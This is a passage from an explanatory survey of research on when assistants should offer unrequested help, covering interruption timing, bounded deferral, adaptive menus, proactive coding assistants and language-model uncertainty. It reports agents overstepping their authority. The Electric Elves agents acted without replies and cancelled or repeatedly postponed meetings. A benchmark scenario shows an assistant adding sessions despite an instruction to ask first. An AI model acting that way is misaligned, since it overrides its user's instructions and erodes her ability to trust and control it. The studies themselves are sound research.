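Horvitz suggested two ways to use such a model. The assistant can decide whether to offer help and then hold the offer until the user is probably ready, or it can make the utilities change with time. Suppose an appointment window is worth 1.0 to a user who wants it and has finished reading, but only 0.5 if she is still reading. Each second of delay subtracts 0.02, because she may begin opening the calendar herself. For a message of a certain length, the chance that she has finished is 20 percent after two seconds, 70 percent after five, 95 percent after eight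 and 100 percent after twelve. The window is then worth 0.56 after two seconds, 0.75 after five, about 0.82 after eight and 0.76 after twelve, so eight seconds is the best of these four moments. If the message were longer, she would finish later and the best moment would be later too.

The LookOut data show when people asked for help, which isn't quite the same as when they would have welcomed an offer. Someone who clicked after six seconds may have spent two of them deciding to schedule and reaching for the icon. The data also come only from messages that led to scheduling, so they can't show how much an early offer bothers someone who didn't want one. Experiments that interrupt people at different moments are better evidence about this.

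### Four ways to interrupt someone

McFarlane compared four methods of interrupting people and first reported the results in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (1999). His 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, at three different places, to be saved. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small matching puzzles interrupted the game. Each puzzle showed a colored shape, and the player chose which of two others matched it by shape or by color. The puzzle completely covered the game, but the diplomats kept falling while it was hidden.

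Every participant tried all four methods, after about an hour of practice:

| Method | When a puzzle appeared | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | Players did the puzzles promptly | Most wrong matches and most switching between tasks |
| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a brief flash announced it | Most diplomats saved | Players put off the puzzles and left more of them undone |
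| Mediated | When few diplomats were on the screen | Less switching than with immediate interruption | Fewer diplomats saved than with negotiation |
| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Least switching | Fewest diplomats saved |

McFarlane gives one player's scores as an example. Out of 118 diplomats in two rounds, this player saved 80 without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

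McFarlane concluded that negotiation was the best method overall, but that immediate interruption was best when small delays in handling the interruption were critical. The red check mark on LookOut's icon was an unobtrusive form of negotiation, since it showed that the program had something to offer and let the user decide when to look.

The mediated method did poorly in McFarlane's experiment, but its mediator measured how busy people were only by the number of diplomats on the screen. It ignored their positions, although two who are about to hit the ground need more attention than three who have just jumped. It also released puzzles during busy periods if too many had built up. So the experiment shows that a crude mediator does worse than letting people choose the moment, but a better one might do well.

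The results also bear on who should set an assistant's utilities. People's descriptions of their own skill at handling interruptions didn't predict how well they played, and neither did their ratings of each method on a scale from 0 to 10. But when they ranked the methods, they tended to play better with the ones they ranked higher. A user who can't say whether an unwanted window is worth 0.2 or 0.4 may therefore still be able to try two settings and pick the better one. No single setting would have pleased everyone, since seventeen participants liked negotiation best but five ranked it last.

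The game modeled jobs like air traffic control and emergency dispatch, where events continue during an interruption, but a half-written report doesn't change while its author answers a question. McFarlane also told the players that the puzzles were as important as the game, whereas a user can ignore an assistant's offer. Negotiation might therefore matter less in an office than in the game, or its delays might do less harm.

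### Breaks between subtasks

In *If Not Now, When?*, Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey of the University of Illinois tested whether the same interruption is less annoying between two steps of a task than in the middle of one. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and note where each step ended. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of the steps people agreed on least.

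Sixteen students then corrected a document, wrote a summary of a short film clip, and searched faculty web pages for a publication. In most trials, a window showing the opening of a news story filled the screen, and the students had to choose the story's title from three options. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and sent the window at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment or a random one. In the editing task, for example, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the predicted worst was during one.

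Students rated their annoyance 56 percent lower when they were interrupted at the best moment than at the worst. They also reported less frustration, time pressure and mental effort, and rated the program 43 percent more respectful of their work. Annoyance was 43 percent lower and respect 27 percent higher at the best moments than at random ones, which are a more relevant comparison for an assistant that ignores what its user is doing. The students received the same kind of interruption in each case, so the improvement came from timing alone.

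However, the timing of the interruption did not significantly affect how well students thought they had done the task or how demanding they found it. The experiment was also small, and a person had to watch the screen to recognize the right moments.

Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, tested statistical models that detected breaks in unfamiliar tasks reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling large breaks from small ones. In another study, they found that delivering notifications at breaks reduced frustration and reaction time compared with delivering them immediately. An assistant that can find a break may therefore be able to reduce annoyance even if it can't tell how large the break is.

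### Waiting for a free moment, up to a limit

A program that waits for a break may wait so long that some messages become useless. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a compromise called bounded deferral. If the user is busy when an alert arrives, the program holds it until she is free or a preset time limit runs out, whichever comes first.

Whether this is practical depends on how long people stay busy. The researchers studied 113 colleagues at Microsoft who had set rules for when they counted as busy, based on what they were doing on the computer and whether anyone was talking nearby. Over three working days, the software recorded 4,803 busy periods. They lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

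An alert can arrive partway through a busy period, so Horvitz and colleagues argue that alerts would wait less than these figures suggest. That holds within any one period, but more alerts arrive in long periods than in short ones. Suppose someone is busy once for 10 seconds and once for 110. The average period is 60 seconds, but 11 out of 12 alerts that arrive at random while she is busy will arrive in the long one. The average wait is therefore about 51 seconds, rather than 30, which is half the average period. The 4,803 periods varied a lot in length, with a standard deviation of about 52 seconds. If alerts arrived at random during them, the average wait would be about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average period but still short for most email.

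The researchers then applied the method to a week of email for two people. With a four-minute limit, the number of alerts that would have interrupted a program manager while busy fell from 20 to 4, and the number for the leader of a software team fell from 80 to none. The researchers calculated these figures by comparing the times of incoming mail with records of when each person was busy. They didn't actually delay any alerts, so the study can't show whether people would have been less distracted or would have worried about what they were missing.

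After this study, the team built a version that let users set different limits for email of low, medium and high urgency. It displayed a forecast of how many interruptions each setting would cause, based on the user's recent mail and busy periods. This is easier to understand than a confidence threshold because the user can see that a longer limit might mean two interruptions an hour instead of six.

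Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, also treat the maximum time to hold an alert as a decision problem. Suppose, for example, that interrupting a busy user causes a loss of 0.3, interrupting a free user causes none, and each minute of delay causes a loss of 0.05. Holding the alert for another minute is worthwhile if the chance that the user becomes free in that minute, multiplied by 0.3, is more than 0.05, so the chance must be above about 17 percent.

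If this chance and the harm from delay never changed, there would be no reason for a limit, because the program should either deliver the alert immediately or hold it for as long as necessary. A limit makes sense when delay becomes more harmful over time, as with a reminder about a meeting that starts in ten minutes, or when someone who has already been busy for half an hour is less likely to stop in the next minute than someone who has just begun.

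### What if nobody answers?

An assistant that asks a question, unlike one that only delivers an alert, needs an answer. LookOut's animated character waited for a reply and, if none came, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if the user was more likely to want help, or if the microphone picked up sounds like "hmmm" or "uh" that suggested she was thinking. Giving up did little harm, because she could still make the appointment herself.

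Giving up was more harmful for the office agents of the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe described the project in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002). Each member of their research group had an agent, called Friday, which could reschedule a meeting if its user was running late or volunteer its user to give a talk. An early version learned from the user's past decisions when to act or ask. If it asked and got no reply within a time limit, it acted on its own.

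This led to embarrassing mistakes. One agent canceled its user's meeting with the director of his division. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. An agent also postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned about postponing didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Part of the problem was that the agent chose only once between acting and asking. Asking works if the user replies, but someone late for a meeting is often away from her computer. The agent can't wait forever, because her colleagues are already in the meeting room. When the time limit ran out, the agent fell back on the same uncertain guess that had led it to ask.

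The researchers replaced this single choice with planned sequences of actions, which they called transfer-of-control strategies. An agent might ask its user, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, and decide itself only if she still hadn't replied. To find the best sequence, they used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action's value depends on its immediate effects and the situations it could lead to.

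### How long should the assistant wait for a reply?

Suppose a meeting is due to start and the user may not be coming. Her agent can decide immediately whether the others should start without her. This decision has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, which would lose 10 points, so deciding immediately loses 3 points on average. The agent can also ask her and wait. In each five-minute period there is a 30 percent chance that she replies, and her reply removes the risk of a mistake. But waiting delays her colleagues, which loses 0.2 points in the first five minutes, 0.6 in the next five, and so on, rising by 0.4 each time.

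Another five minutes of waiting has a 30 percent chance of avoiding an expected loss of 3 points, so it is worth 0.9 points. That is more than the 0.2 or 0.6 lost in the first two periods but less than the 1.0 lost in the next. The agent should therefore wait ten minutes and then act. The average losses for different plans confirm this:

| Plan | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 3.00 |
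| Ask, then act after 5 minutes | 2.30 |
| Ask, then act after 10 minutes | 2.09 |
| Ask, then act after 15 minutes | 2.14 |
| Ask, then act after 20 minutes | 2.31 |
| Ask, and never act without a reply | 3.78 |

An agent that never acts without a reply does worse here than one that never asks, even though it never makes a wrong guess.

Now suppose the agent can also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. This loses 0.7 points, but it gives the user more time to reply while her colleagues go back to work, so waiting loses nothing more until the new starting time. If the agent asks, waits five minutes, postpones the meeting, and acts at the new time if it still has no reply, the average loss falls to 1.41.

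If every postponement lost only 0.7 points, however, the agent should never act by itself but keep postponing until the user replied, much as the early agent did almost 50 times. The model has to account for people becoming more annoyed each time. If another postponement lost 2.1 points, for example, acting would be better.

The example assumes that the user is as likely to reply in the third period as in the first. In practice, a user who hasn't replied for ten minutes may be driving or asleep, so she is probably less likely to reply in the next five. She is also less likely to be on her way to the meeting room with her phone in her hand, so the agent may become more confident that she isn't coming. Both are reasons for the agent to act sooner.

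Silence isn't evidence that the user has given permission, though. Tang and colleagues' model of proactive assistants separates the user's permissions from the assistant's estimate of what she wants. The assistant can use an ignored question, like a rejection or a correction, to revise that estimate. The permission record lists what the assistant may do, for what purpose and until when, and only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter it. An agent that has never had permission to cancel meetings therefore can't gain it by asking and waiting ten minutes. If it is authorized to message her colleagues, it could tell them that it hasn't heard from her and let them decide.

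### Messages planned in advance

An assistant may also plan to contact the user hours or days later, and by then its message may no longer make sense. In Yang's *Proactive AI* (2026), for example, a user tells an assistant she has an interview the next day, and the assistant schedules a message for the morning to wish her luck. If she later says the interview has been canceled, an ordinary timer will still send the message.

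In Yang's design, a scheduled message goes out only after the language model has checked it against the latest conversation. The model can confirm, change, postpone or cancel the message. If the user writes something while the model is still deciding, the software discards the decision and starts again with the new information.

The assistant can plan a later message in two ways. For a message due in a few seconds or minutes, it can write the text in advance. For a follow-up the next day, it can store only the reason for getting in touch, then decide at the time whether to write and what to say. The language model proposes these plans, but conventional software with fixed rules handles the timing and checks whether the assistant may contact the user, for example by applying quiet hours or a limit on how often it writes.

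Yang also requires that users can inspect planned messages and the reasons for them, and revoke any they don't want. LookOut let users hover over its icon to see what it was about to do with the email in front of them. A list of planned messages also shows them what is due tomorrow or next week, when they may have forgotten what they said to prompt it. Users can stop an unwanted interruption before it happens, but only if they look at the list.

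Users can also set a limit on how long the assistant may stay silent. Once that time has passed and the other rules allow contact, the assistant must send at least one message, even if it would otherwise have stayed silent. Bounded deferral also has a deadline, but it applies to an alert the program already has, whereas this assistant may have to come up with something to say. This could suit someone who wants a tutor to check on her regularly, but in a work assistant it would produce interruptions that Horvitz's calculation would rule out. Yang built a working prototype and illustrated it with a sample conversation, but did not report testing whether people found the messages welcome or well timed.

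## Does help that nobody asked for improve people's work?

Unrequested help has made people faster in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. Even when it makes them faster, they may like the software less, feel less in control of it or trust it less. For example, an assistant that files an invoice correctly saves its user time even if she didn't want help with it.

In the 1997 debates, Shneiderman expected software that changes by itself to disorient people, while Maes expected it to relieve them of work. Experiments could test both claims, and some of the most careful tests used menus and toolbars. Rearranging a menu is about the smallest thing a program can do unasked, and researchers can time every click.

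### Menus that rearrange themselves

In an early experiment by Greenberg and Witten, people found names in a telephone directory faster when the menu adjusted itself to give shorter paths to the names they looked up most. Findlater and McGrenere's *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* describes this result and reports a 2004 experiment in which people were instead slower with a menu that adjusted itself than with a fixed one. The experiment also included a menu that users could arrange themselves.

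Every menu had a short section at the top for four items. In the static version, the researchers filled this section with the items each person would need most, and it stayed fixed. In the adaptive version, the program updated the items based on what the person had used most often and most recently. In the adaptable version, the section started empty, and people moved items into it with arrow buttons.

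Twenty-seven students made the same 200 selections twice with each version. They could customize the adaptable menus during the break between rounds, and the main results come from the second round. The selections came from an administrative assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, but the researchers disguised the labels, so "File" might become "Cities" and "New" "Paris".

| Version | Average time, all 27 students | Average time, the 22 who customized | Students who liked it best |
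|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

The adaptive menus were about 8 percent slower than the static ones, and fifteen students called them the most frustrating. This supports Shneiderman, but the comparison favored the static menus, because the researchers chose the static items by looking ahead at the selections, which no designer can do for a real user. The adaptive menus started with the same items, so the program could easily make a good arrangement worse. In the first round, students took 354 seconds with the adaptive menus and 411 with the adaptable ones, which were still in their original order. The adaptive menus' good starting arrangement explains some of that difference, but they were probably still better than menus that nobody had arranged.

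Students who arranged their own menus did as well with them as with the static ones, but the average student spent 142 seconds customizing. Those who customized saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menus, so they would need nearly 1,100 selections to make up that time. The administrative assistant had taken about four weeks to make 200 selections, so she would have needed about five months.

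Speed didn't determine what people liked. Only four students preferred the static menus, and sixteen believed they had been most efficient with the adaptable ones, although these were not the fastest overall. In an earlier field study of Word 2000, which Findlater and McGrenere also describe, 65 percent of people using the program for their own work preferred an interface they had set up themselves, and 15 percent preferred Microsoft's self-adjusting menus.

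### Is it worse to be unpredictable or to be wrong?

A menu that rearranges itself may annoy people because they can't predict it or because it is often wrong. In 2008, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested these two causes separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They showed 23 volunteers, all experienced with office software, a picture of a button to find and click in a modified version of Word. An extra toolbar held copies of eight buttons. The predictable version showed the eight buttons the person had used most recently. In the unpredictable version, the buttons changed at random, but the researchers had fixed the sequence in advance so that the toolbar still contained the right button 50 or 70 percent of the time.

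| Toolbar | How often it had the right button | Average time | Felt in control (1 to 7) | Frustrating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 50% | 199 seconds | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Predictable | 70% | 177 seconds | 5.05 | 2.73 |
| Random | 50% | 196 seconds | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Random | 70% | 176 seconds | 4.27 | 2.55 |

Higher accuracy made people about 10 percent faster in this task, but predictability had no significant effect on their speed. Accuracy and predictability both increased people's sense of control, so Shneiderman was right that unpredictable software makes people feel less in control. But people felt almost as much in control with a random toolbar that was right 70 percent of the time as with a predictable one that was right half the time, and they finished 23 seconds sooner with the random one.

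The result probably differs from Findlater and McGrenere's because their adaptive menus moved items, and a student who remembered where "Paris" was might find it somewhere else. The toolbar only copied buttons and left the originals where they were, so a wrong guess wasted no more than a glance. People seemed to judge whether the glance was worthwhile. In a small eye-tracking follow-up, they looked at the toolbar first 79 percent of the time when it was more accurate and 66 percent when it was less accurate. They also looked there in vain less often when it was predictable, 34 percent of the time instead of 41, so predictability did help a little.

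The timed comparison by Gajos and colleagues didn't include a version without the extra toolbar, although they chose the toolbar design because an earlier experiment had found it better than an ordinary interface. Each test lasted five minutes at most, and the mistakes were harmless. People who accept a toolbar that is wrong 30 percent of the time might not accept a mail program that deletes the wrong message that often.

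### A talking face with good timing

An assistant that talks is harder to ignore than a toolbar. *Be Quiet?* (Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, 2003) tested help more like the Office Assistant's, spoken aloud by an animated face in the corner of the screen.

The researchers built a text editor that nobody could have used before. It had no menus, the mouse didn't work, and each of its 18 commands was a combination of keys. Forty-nine students at Georgia Tech watched a training video and then made 25 changes to a document. One group had a printed list of the commands. A second group could ask the face questions, and a third could do the same and also received suggestions they hadn't asked for. The students thought the face was a computer program, but a researcher in the next room chose what it said, as in Microsoft's hidden-expert studies.

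The researcher could have the face suggest a command only when a student was doing something the long way, such as moving the cursor one character at a time, or when the next step was obvious, such as pasting after copying. The researcher never suggested a command the student had already used or asked about, and suggested each command at most once.

| Average per student | Printed list | Answers only | Answers and suggestions |
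|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 805 seconds | 869 seconds | 874 seconds |
| Commands issued | 939 | 970 | 730 |
| Times the student got help | 8.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| Commands recalled afterwards | 10.8 | 11.6 | 12.1 |

Only the difference in how often students got help was statistically significant. The students who received suggestions issued about a quarter fewer commands than those who got only answers, but students varied so much that this could have been chance. Unrequested help may still have made a difference, but one too small to detect with groups of this size.

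Twelve of the 15 students who received suggestions reacted favorably, and as a group they agreed strongly that the suggestions came at the right time. But just four of the 18 students who got only answers thought they would welcome suggestions. All the students knew the Office Assistant and generally disliked it, which may have affected what they expected. If so, asking people whether they want unrequested help may mostly measure their experience of bad examples.

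Like the Office Assistant, Xiao and colleagues' assistant had a face and interrupted people, but students who received suggestions found it no more annoying than those who received none. This fits the view that the Office Assistant was unpopular mainly because of when and why it appeared. However, the students used Xiao and colleagues' assistant for only about 15 minutes, and one said it might get annoying. The human operator was also better at recognizing what people were doing than software of the time would have been, so the result is close to a best case.

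### Proactive help for programmers

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o instead of a human operator. Sixty-five students did two 20-minute programming sessions, one with an ordinary chat assistant and one with an assistant that also made unprompted suggestions. The tasks included adding features to an online store and working with an unfamiliar software library.

Students completed 12 to 18 percent more tasks with the proactive assistants than with the ordinary chat. The standard version of the assistant made suggestions when a student had been idle for five seconds, but at most once every 20 seconds. It also made one immediately when the student's code produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary, which the student could open or ignore. Some students could also preview the suggested changes in their own code before accepting them.

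One version of the assistant waited five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three. Students were still more productive with it than with the ordinary chat, but the share who preferred it to the chat was half that for the version with fewer suggestions. A company that measured only completed tasks could easily release the version people liked less. But the researchers also removed some of the model's instructions in this version, so the frequency of suggestions may not have been the only reason for the drop.

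The study's main weakness is that the proactive assistant could read the student's code, while the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. To ask the chat assistant about a bug, a student had to copy the relevant lines into the chat and explain the problem. Some or all of the gain may therefore have come from access to the code rather than from unrequested help. The proactive versions also had a button for requesting a suggestion, so some of their help was requested. A fairer test would give both assistants the button and access to the code, and let only one make suggestions unprompted.

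Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, tested what happens when the assistant can also change the code. Their 18 participants each used three versions. The first responded only to prompts and to comments in the code. The second also sent messages and edited the code unprompted, at what its rules identified as breaks between subtasks. The third added a cursor that showed where the assistant was working, and it could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

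People spent less time making sense of the assistant's responses with the second version than with the first, but the second version disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the assistant was doing. The third version disrupted them significantly less and made them more aware of what it was doing. They said it felt more like working with a partner than using a tool.

This is a good argument for combining the two approaches from 1997. The third version kept its actions visible, as Shneiderman recommends for direct manipulation, but it still took the initiative. The results also suggest that waiting for a break isn't always enough. Adamczyk and Bailey found that alerts are less annoying during a break, but an alert doesn't change the document the person is about to return to. The experiment tested the cursor and the attached conversations together, so it can't show which helped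 more, and 18 people are too few to show much about differences between programmers.

### Help on request or help when stuck?

Users can also set the rule for when help arrives. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 66 people recruited online, using Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way until a red car can leave the board. A third had no help. Another third could press a button to have the computer make the next few moves. The rest chose an idle time before each puzzle, such as ten seconds, and the computer made some moves whenever they had done nothing for that long. A search algorithm produced the moves and always followed the shortest solution, so the quality of the help was the same in both groups that received it.

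Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost a cent for every second and five cents for every move the computer made. They received their average remaining budget as a bonus. The computer took up to a second per move, so its help saved money only if the player would have needed more than about six seconds to make as much progress alone.

Help that arrived on a timer and help that people requested with a button both reduced wasted moves, but neither got people significantly further in the puzzles. People without help kept more money than those with the timer, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The two groups with help did about equally well and used about the same amount of help. A timer can detect that someone is stuck only after she has lost some time. People in the timer group were idle for an average of 7.3 seconds before help arrived, compared with 4.7 seconds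 for those who pressed the button.

The researchers report that people viewed help from the timer more positively than help from the button. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the timer's help at 5.0 on average for helpfulness, compared with 4.1 for the button's, and at 4.8 for quality, compared with 3.8. With 22 people in each group, both differences could be due to chance. They became significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often people used help or how far they got in the puzzles. But the type of help may have affected both of these, so adjusting for them could introduce an error as easily as remove one. The researchers made 15 such comparisons, and four were significant. These results justify a larger study, but they aren't strong evidence that people prefer a timer.

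It is also debatable whether the timer's help was unrequested, because the player had chosen the delay and the number of moves beforehand, much as a seller gave Maes's Kasbah agents a minimum price and a deadline. The experiment therefore tests whether people would rather ask each time or give a standing instruction, and their preferences seem to differ. Some people with the button wished the computer would step in when they were stuck, while one with the timer wanted a button. Among those who had no help, ten of the 12 who planned their moves said they would want help only on request, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error would have preferred help to appear after failed attempts.

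Sometimes people can't ask for help because they don't know what they want. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, studied people who were bored with their social media feed but couldn't say what they wanted instead. Their program waited until someone had scrolled through about 20 posts, then showed a button. If the user tapped it, the program described the feed, for example as 75 percent food and fashion, and offered a few directions to choose from. In a test with 28 people, users explored an average of 7.4 categories of content with this program, compared with 4.1 with a chat assistant that waited for them to begin. Users also found more pleasant surprises with the program than with the chat assistant.

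This supports Maes's point that people sometimes want a suggestion rather than a search tool. But the typical user of the chat assistant typed 73 characters and the typical user of the program typed none, so the benefit may have come from having options to click. A chat assistant that offered the same options when the user opened it might have worked as well. Seeing more categories also isn't necessarily better for the user. Xie and Qi are affiliated with Xiaohongshu, which runs such a feed.

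### What one overstep does to trust

The experiments so far involved help that people could dismiss or undo fairly easily. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that act in people's calendars and accounts over several days, where trust matters more. The paper introduces Proactivity-Gym, a simulation with ten scenarios that each cover seven to ten days. A language model plays the user, who may want the assistant to prepare something quietly, suggest it, or do it, depending on the task.

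The researchers tested nine models with up to three kinds of software for running them, for a total of 23 configurations. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, scored highest, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for finding useful work and doing it correctly. But it went as far as the user wanted, and no further, in only 52.4 percent of cases. The other models did so in between 39 and 51 percent. Opus 5 also put urgent work first and postponed the rest 51.7 percent of the time, while every other model did so less than 20 percent of the time.

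Assistants that did better work were only slightly more likely to respect these limits (a correlation of 0.34). More reasoning didn't solve this. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from none to its highest setting increased its score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9, but its scores for trust leveled off.

The researchers also used language models to judge how much a user would trust each assistant, and these judgments mostly followed the quality of the work, with a correlation of 0.70. Opus 5 scored 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for understandability, even though it misjudged how far to go almost half the time. A developer who relied on these scores could conclude that users would be happy with the assistant.

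People reacted differently. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals, all familiar with language models, to read 14 scenarios. In one, a user taking a language class tells her assistant to always ask before adding a review session or a reminder. The assistant asks on the second day, but on the fourth it finds a free slot, adds a session and a reminder without asking, and then reports exactly what it did. The slot is suitable and nothing goes wrong.

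On a five-point scale, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after an overstep like this and rose by only 1.27 when the assistant began to behave properly again. In logs where the assistant behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although readers rated its final action as appropriate. One participant said, "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested."

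The participants tolerated flawed work much more than bad timing. Only 26.7 percent would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing, but 97.8 percent would accept help that the assistant prepared overnight, even if they had to correct it in the morning. When immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and conflicted with nothing, 64.4 percent still preferred overnight help.

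These people were reading about somebody else's assistant, so they had no time to save and no real appointment to lose. Someone whose own assistant has worked well for months might forgive an overstep more easily, or might be angrier. The overstep in the example also broke a direct instruction, so it shows how people react when an assistant does something it wasn't authorized to do, not how they react to unrequested help that nobody has forbidden. A correct result didn't make up for ignoring the instruction, which supports Tang and colleagues' decision to check permission before calculating benefits.

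### Do people learn less?

Maes accepted that she would never learn about cars if someone else always fixed hers. Unrequested help might similarly keep users from learning a skill, but this may depend on whether the assistant tells them how to do something or does it for them.

The face in Xiao and colleagues' experiment only told people which keys to press, and the students who received its suggestions remembered at least as many commands afterwards as those with the printed list. The researchers had thought such help might even improve memory, because people get the information when they need it and don't have to stop to form a question. The students who received suggestions did remember more, but the difference wasn't significant. Xiao and colleagues also describe COACH, an earlier system that gave unrequested advice to people learning the programming language Lisp. Learners who received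 the advice wrote five times as many functions as those who used COACH without it.

The advice may not need to be relevant. In a 2001 study by Mackay, which Xiao and colleagues also discuss, people learned a text editor's commands equally well whether or not the suggestions were related to what they were doing. Mackay concluded that developers should let users switch suggestions on and off instead of trying to make them more intelligent. That makes more sense for someone who wants to learn the program than for someone who is trying to finish a letter.

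Pu and colleagues' 2025 experiment concerns unrequested help, and it is a better guide to current assistants because its assistant edited the code directly. Some participants felt they understood their own code less well and worried that it would be harder to maintain and extend. Others were glad to leave the details to the assistant and focus on the overall design. Both reactions are plausible, but they are impressions. Even if the code did prove harder to maintain, that could be because it was badly written, not because the programmer had lost skill.

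A direct test would have people work with the assistant for some weeks, then do a similar task without it. It would need three groups, one with unrequested help, one with the same help on request and one with no help. Otherwise, a loss of skill could come from using AI at all rather than from who started the exchange. Xiao and colleagues used this structure on a small scale, but they tested memory immediately after about 15 minutes of editing.

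### Which users and tasks are missing?

Speed, sense of control, satisfaction and trust seem to depend on different things. People worked faster with Gajos and colleagues' toolbar when it was right more often, whether or not they could predict it. They felt more in control when it was predictable as well as accurate. People were less satisfied with Chen and colleagues' assistant when it made suggestions too often, even though they got more done. People trusted an assistant less when it didn't follow an instruction, even though its work was correct. Improving one of these outcomes therefore won't reliably fix a problem with another.

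However, each of these findings comes mainly from one experiment, and most people had very little time with the software:

| Study | Participants | Time with each version |
|---|---|---|
| Findlater and McGrenere | 27 students | About 12 minutes |
| Gajos and colleagues | 23 experienced users of office software | 2.5 to 5 minutes |
| Xiao and colleagues | 49 students | About 15 minutes |
| Chen and colleagues | 65 students | 20 minutes |
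| Luo and colleagues | 66 people recruited online | At most 25 minutes for the main puzzles |
| Oh and colleagues | 30 students and professionals | None, because they read scenarios |

A few minutes is certainly too short for people to tire of an assistant, and may be too short for them to get used to one. Longer use could make the help more annoying or more useful. The Office Assistant's tips were probably more annoying the hundredth time, but a person who has used a toolbar for a month may have learned when to look at it.

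Students and people who use computers every day are unlikely to represent everyone. Xiao and colleagues suggested that novices or elderly people might react differently, and Findlater and McGrenere thought that people with cognitive disabilities might find a self-adjusting interface incomprehensible. These groups could also benefit a great deal from help they don't know how to ask for.

The tasks were mostly low-risk. The only money participants could lose was part of a bonus, and no assistant sent a message to a real colleague. The results are therefore weak evidence about help with medication or payments, where one wrong action may matter more than a hundred minutes saved.

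Nearly all of these experiments gave people a task and time to work on it, which is the most important gap in the evidence for Maes's side of the argument. Maes argued for agents to help people who had more to do than they could manage and would otherwise leave some of it undone. For them, a task the assistant has done, perhaps imperfectly, should be compared with one that nobody has done, rather than one they did without help. Oh and colleagues came closest to this comparison with the overnight work that almost everyone said they would accept, but no one in their study had to correct that work the next morning.

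## Can language-model assistants tell when they need to ask?

Language-model assistants often fail to detect that a request leaves out something important. How often they ask depends heavily on the wording of their instructions and on the software that runs them. Horvitz's rule assumes that the assistant already has an estimate of how likely the user is to have a particular goal. LookOut got this estimate from a classifier that only had to classify emails as being about scheduling or not. A language model receives requests of every kind, so it needs either a more general way to estimate what the user wants or training in when to ask that doesn't require a separate estimate.

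### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to have the model list the goals the user might have and write a probability for each, as in Dong and colleagues' method for choosing questions. The software then scales the probabilities to add up to 1 and puts them into the formula.

The stated probability is text that the model generates, like the rest of its reply, and it may be poorly calibrated. A designer can check this by collecting requests for which the user's real goal is known, grouping them by the model's stated probability, and counting how often the user had the goal the model predicted. Suppose that for 200 requests the model gave a 90 percent probability that the user wanted an appointment, but the user wanted one in only 140 of them, or 70 percent. In the scheduling example, the assistant should wait below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.80, and act above 0.80, so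 it would have made appointments when it should have asked.

Once the designer knows this, the software can replace 90 percent with 70 before it applies the rule. Rescaling modestly reduced false alarms in *PRISM*. But the correction may not hold for requests unlike those in the record. Dong and colleagues found that their models were better calibrated for animals than for medical conditions, so a correction based on one subject could easily be wrong for another. The correction also requires finding out what users wanted, and many users will fix a wrong appointment without telling the assistant.

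### Counting how often the readings agree

A designer can run the model several times on the same request instead of asking it for a number. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so repeated runs can give different results. In each run, the model writes its interpretation of the request. The software then groups interpretations that mean the same thing and uses the share of runs in the largest group as the goal probability.

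Suppose a user types "lunch with Priya Thursday". In ten runs, the model reads this seven times as a request for a calendar entry, twice as a request to draft an invitation to Priya, and once as a reminder to book a restaurant. The probability that the user wants a calendar entry is therefore roughly 0.7. Since this is between 0.31 and 0.80, the assistant should ask. It can use the two most common readings to ask whether the user wants the lunch added to their calendar or an invitation sent to Priya.

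Ten readings give only a rough estimate. If the model gives the calendar reading 70 percent of the time in the long run, there is about a 15 percent chance that at least nine of the ten will agree, and the assistant would then act without asking. With 100 readings, the chance of an estimate above 0.80 falls to about 1 percent, but the assistant has to do ten times as much sampling before it can reply.

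Agreement measures how often this model interprets the request in a certain way, which may differ from how often users mean it that way. Taking more readings doesn't correct the difference, because they all come from the same model and may repeat the same misunderstanding. Suppose only 40 percent of the people who type such a line want a calendar entry. With more readings, the estimate gets closer to 0.7, the rate at which the model chooses the calendar reading, and no closer to 0.4. If the model gave the calendar reading all ten times, the estimate would be 1.0 and the assistant would act, even though at the true probability acting is worth only 0.52 and asking is worth 0.82.

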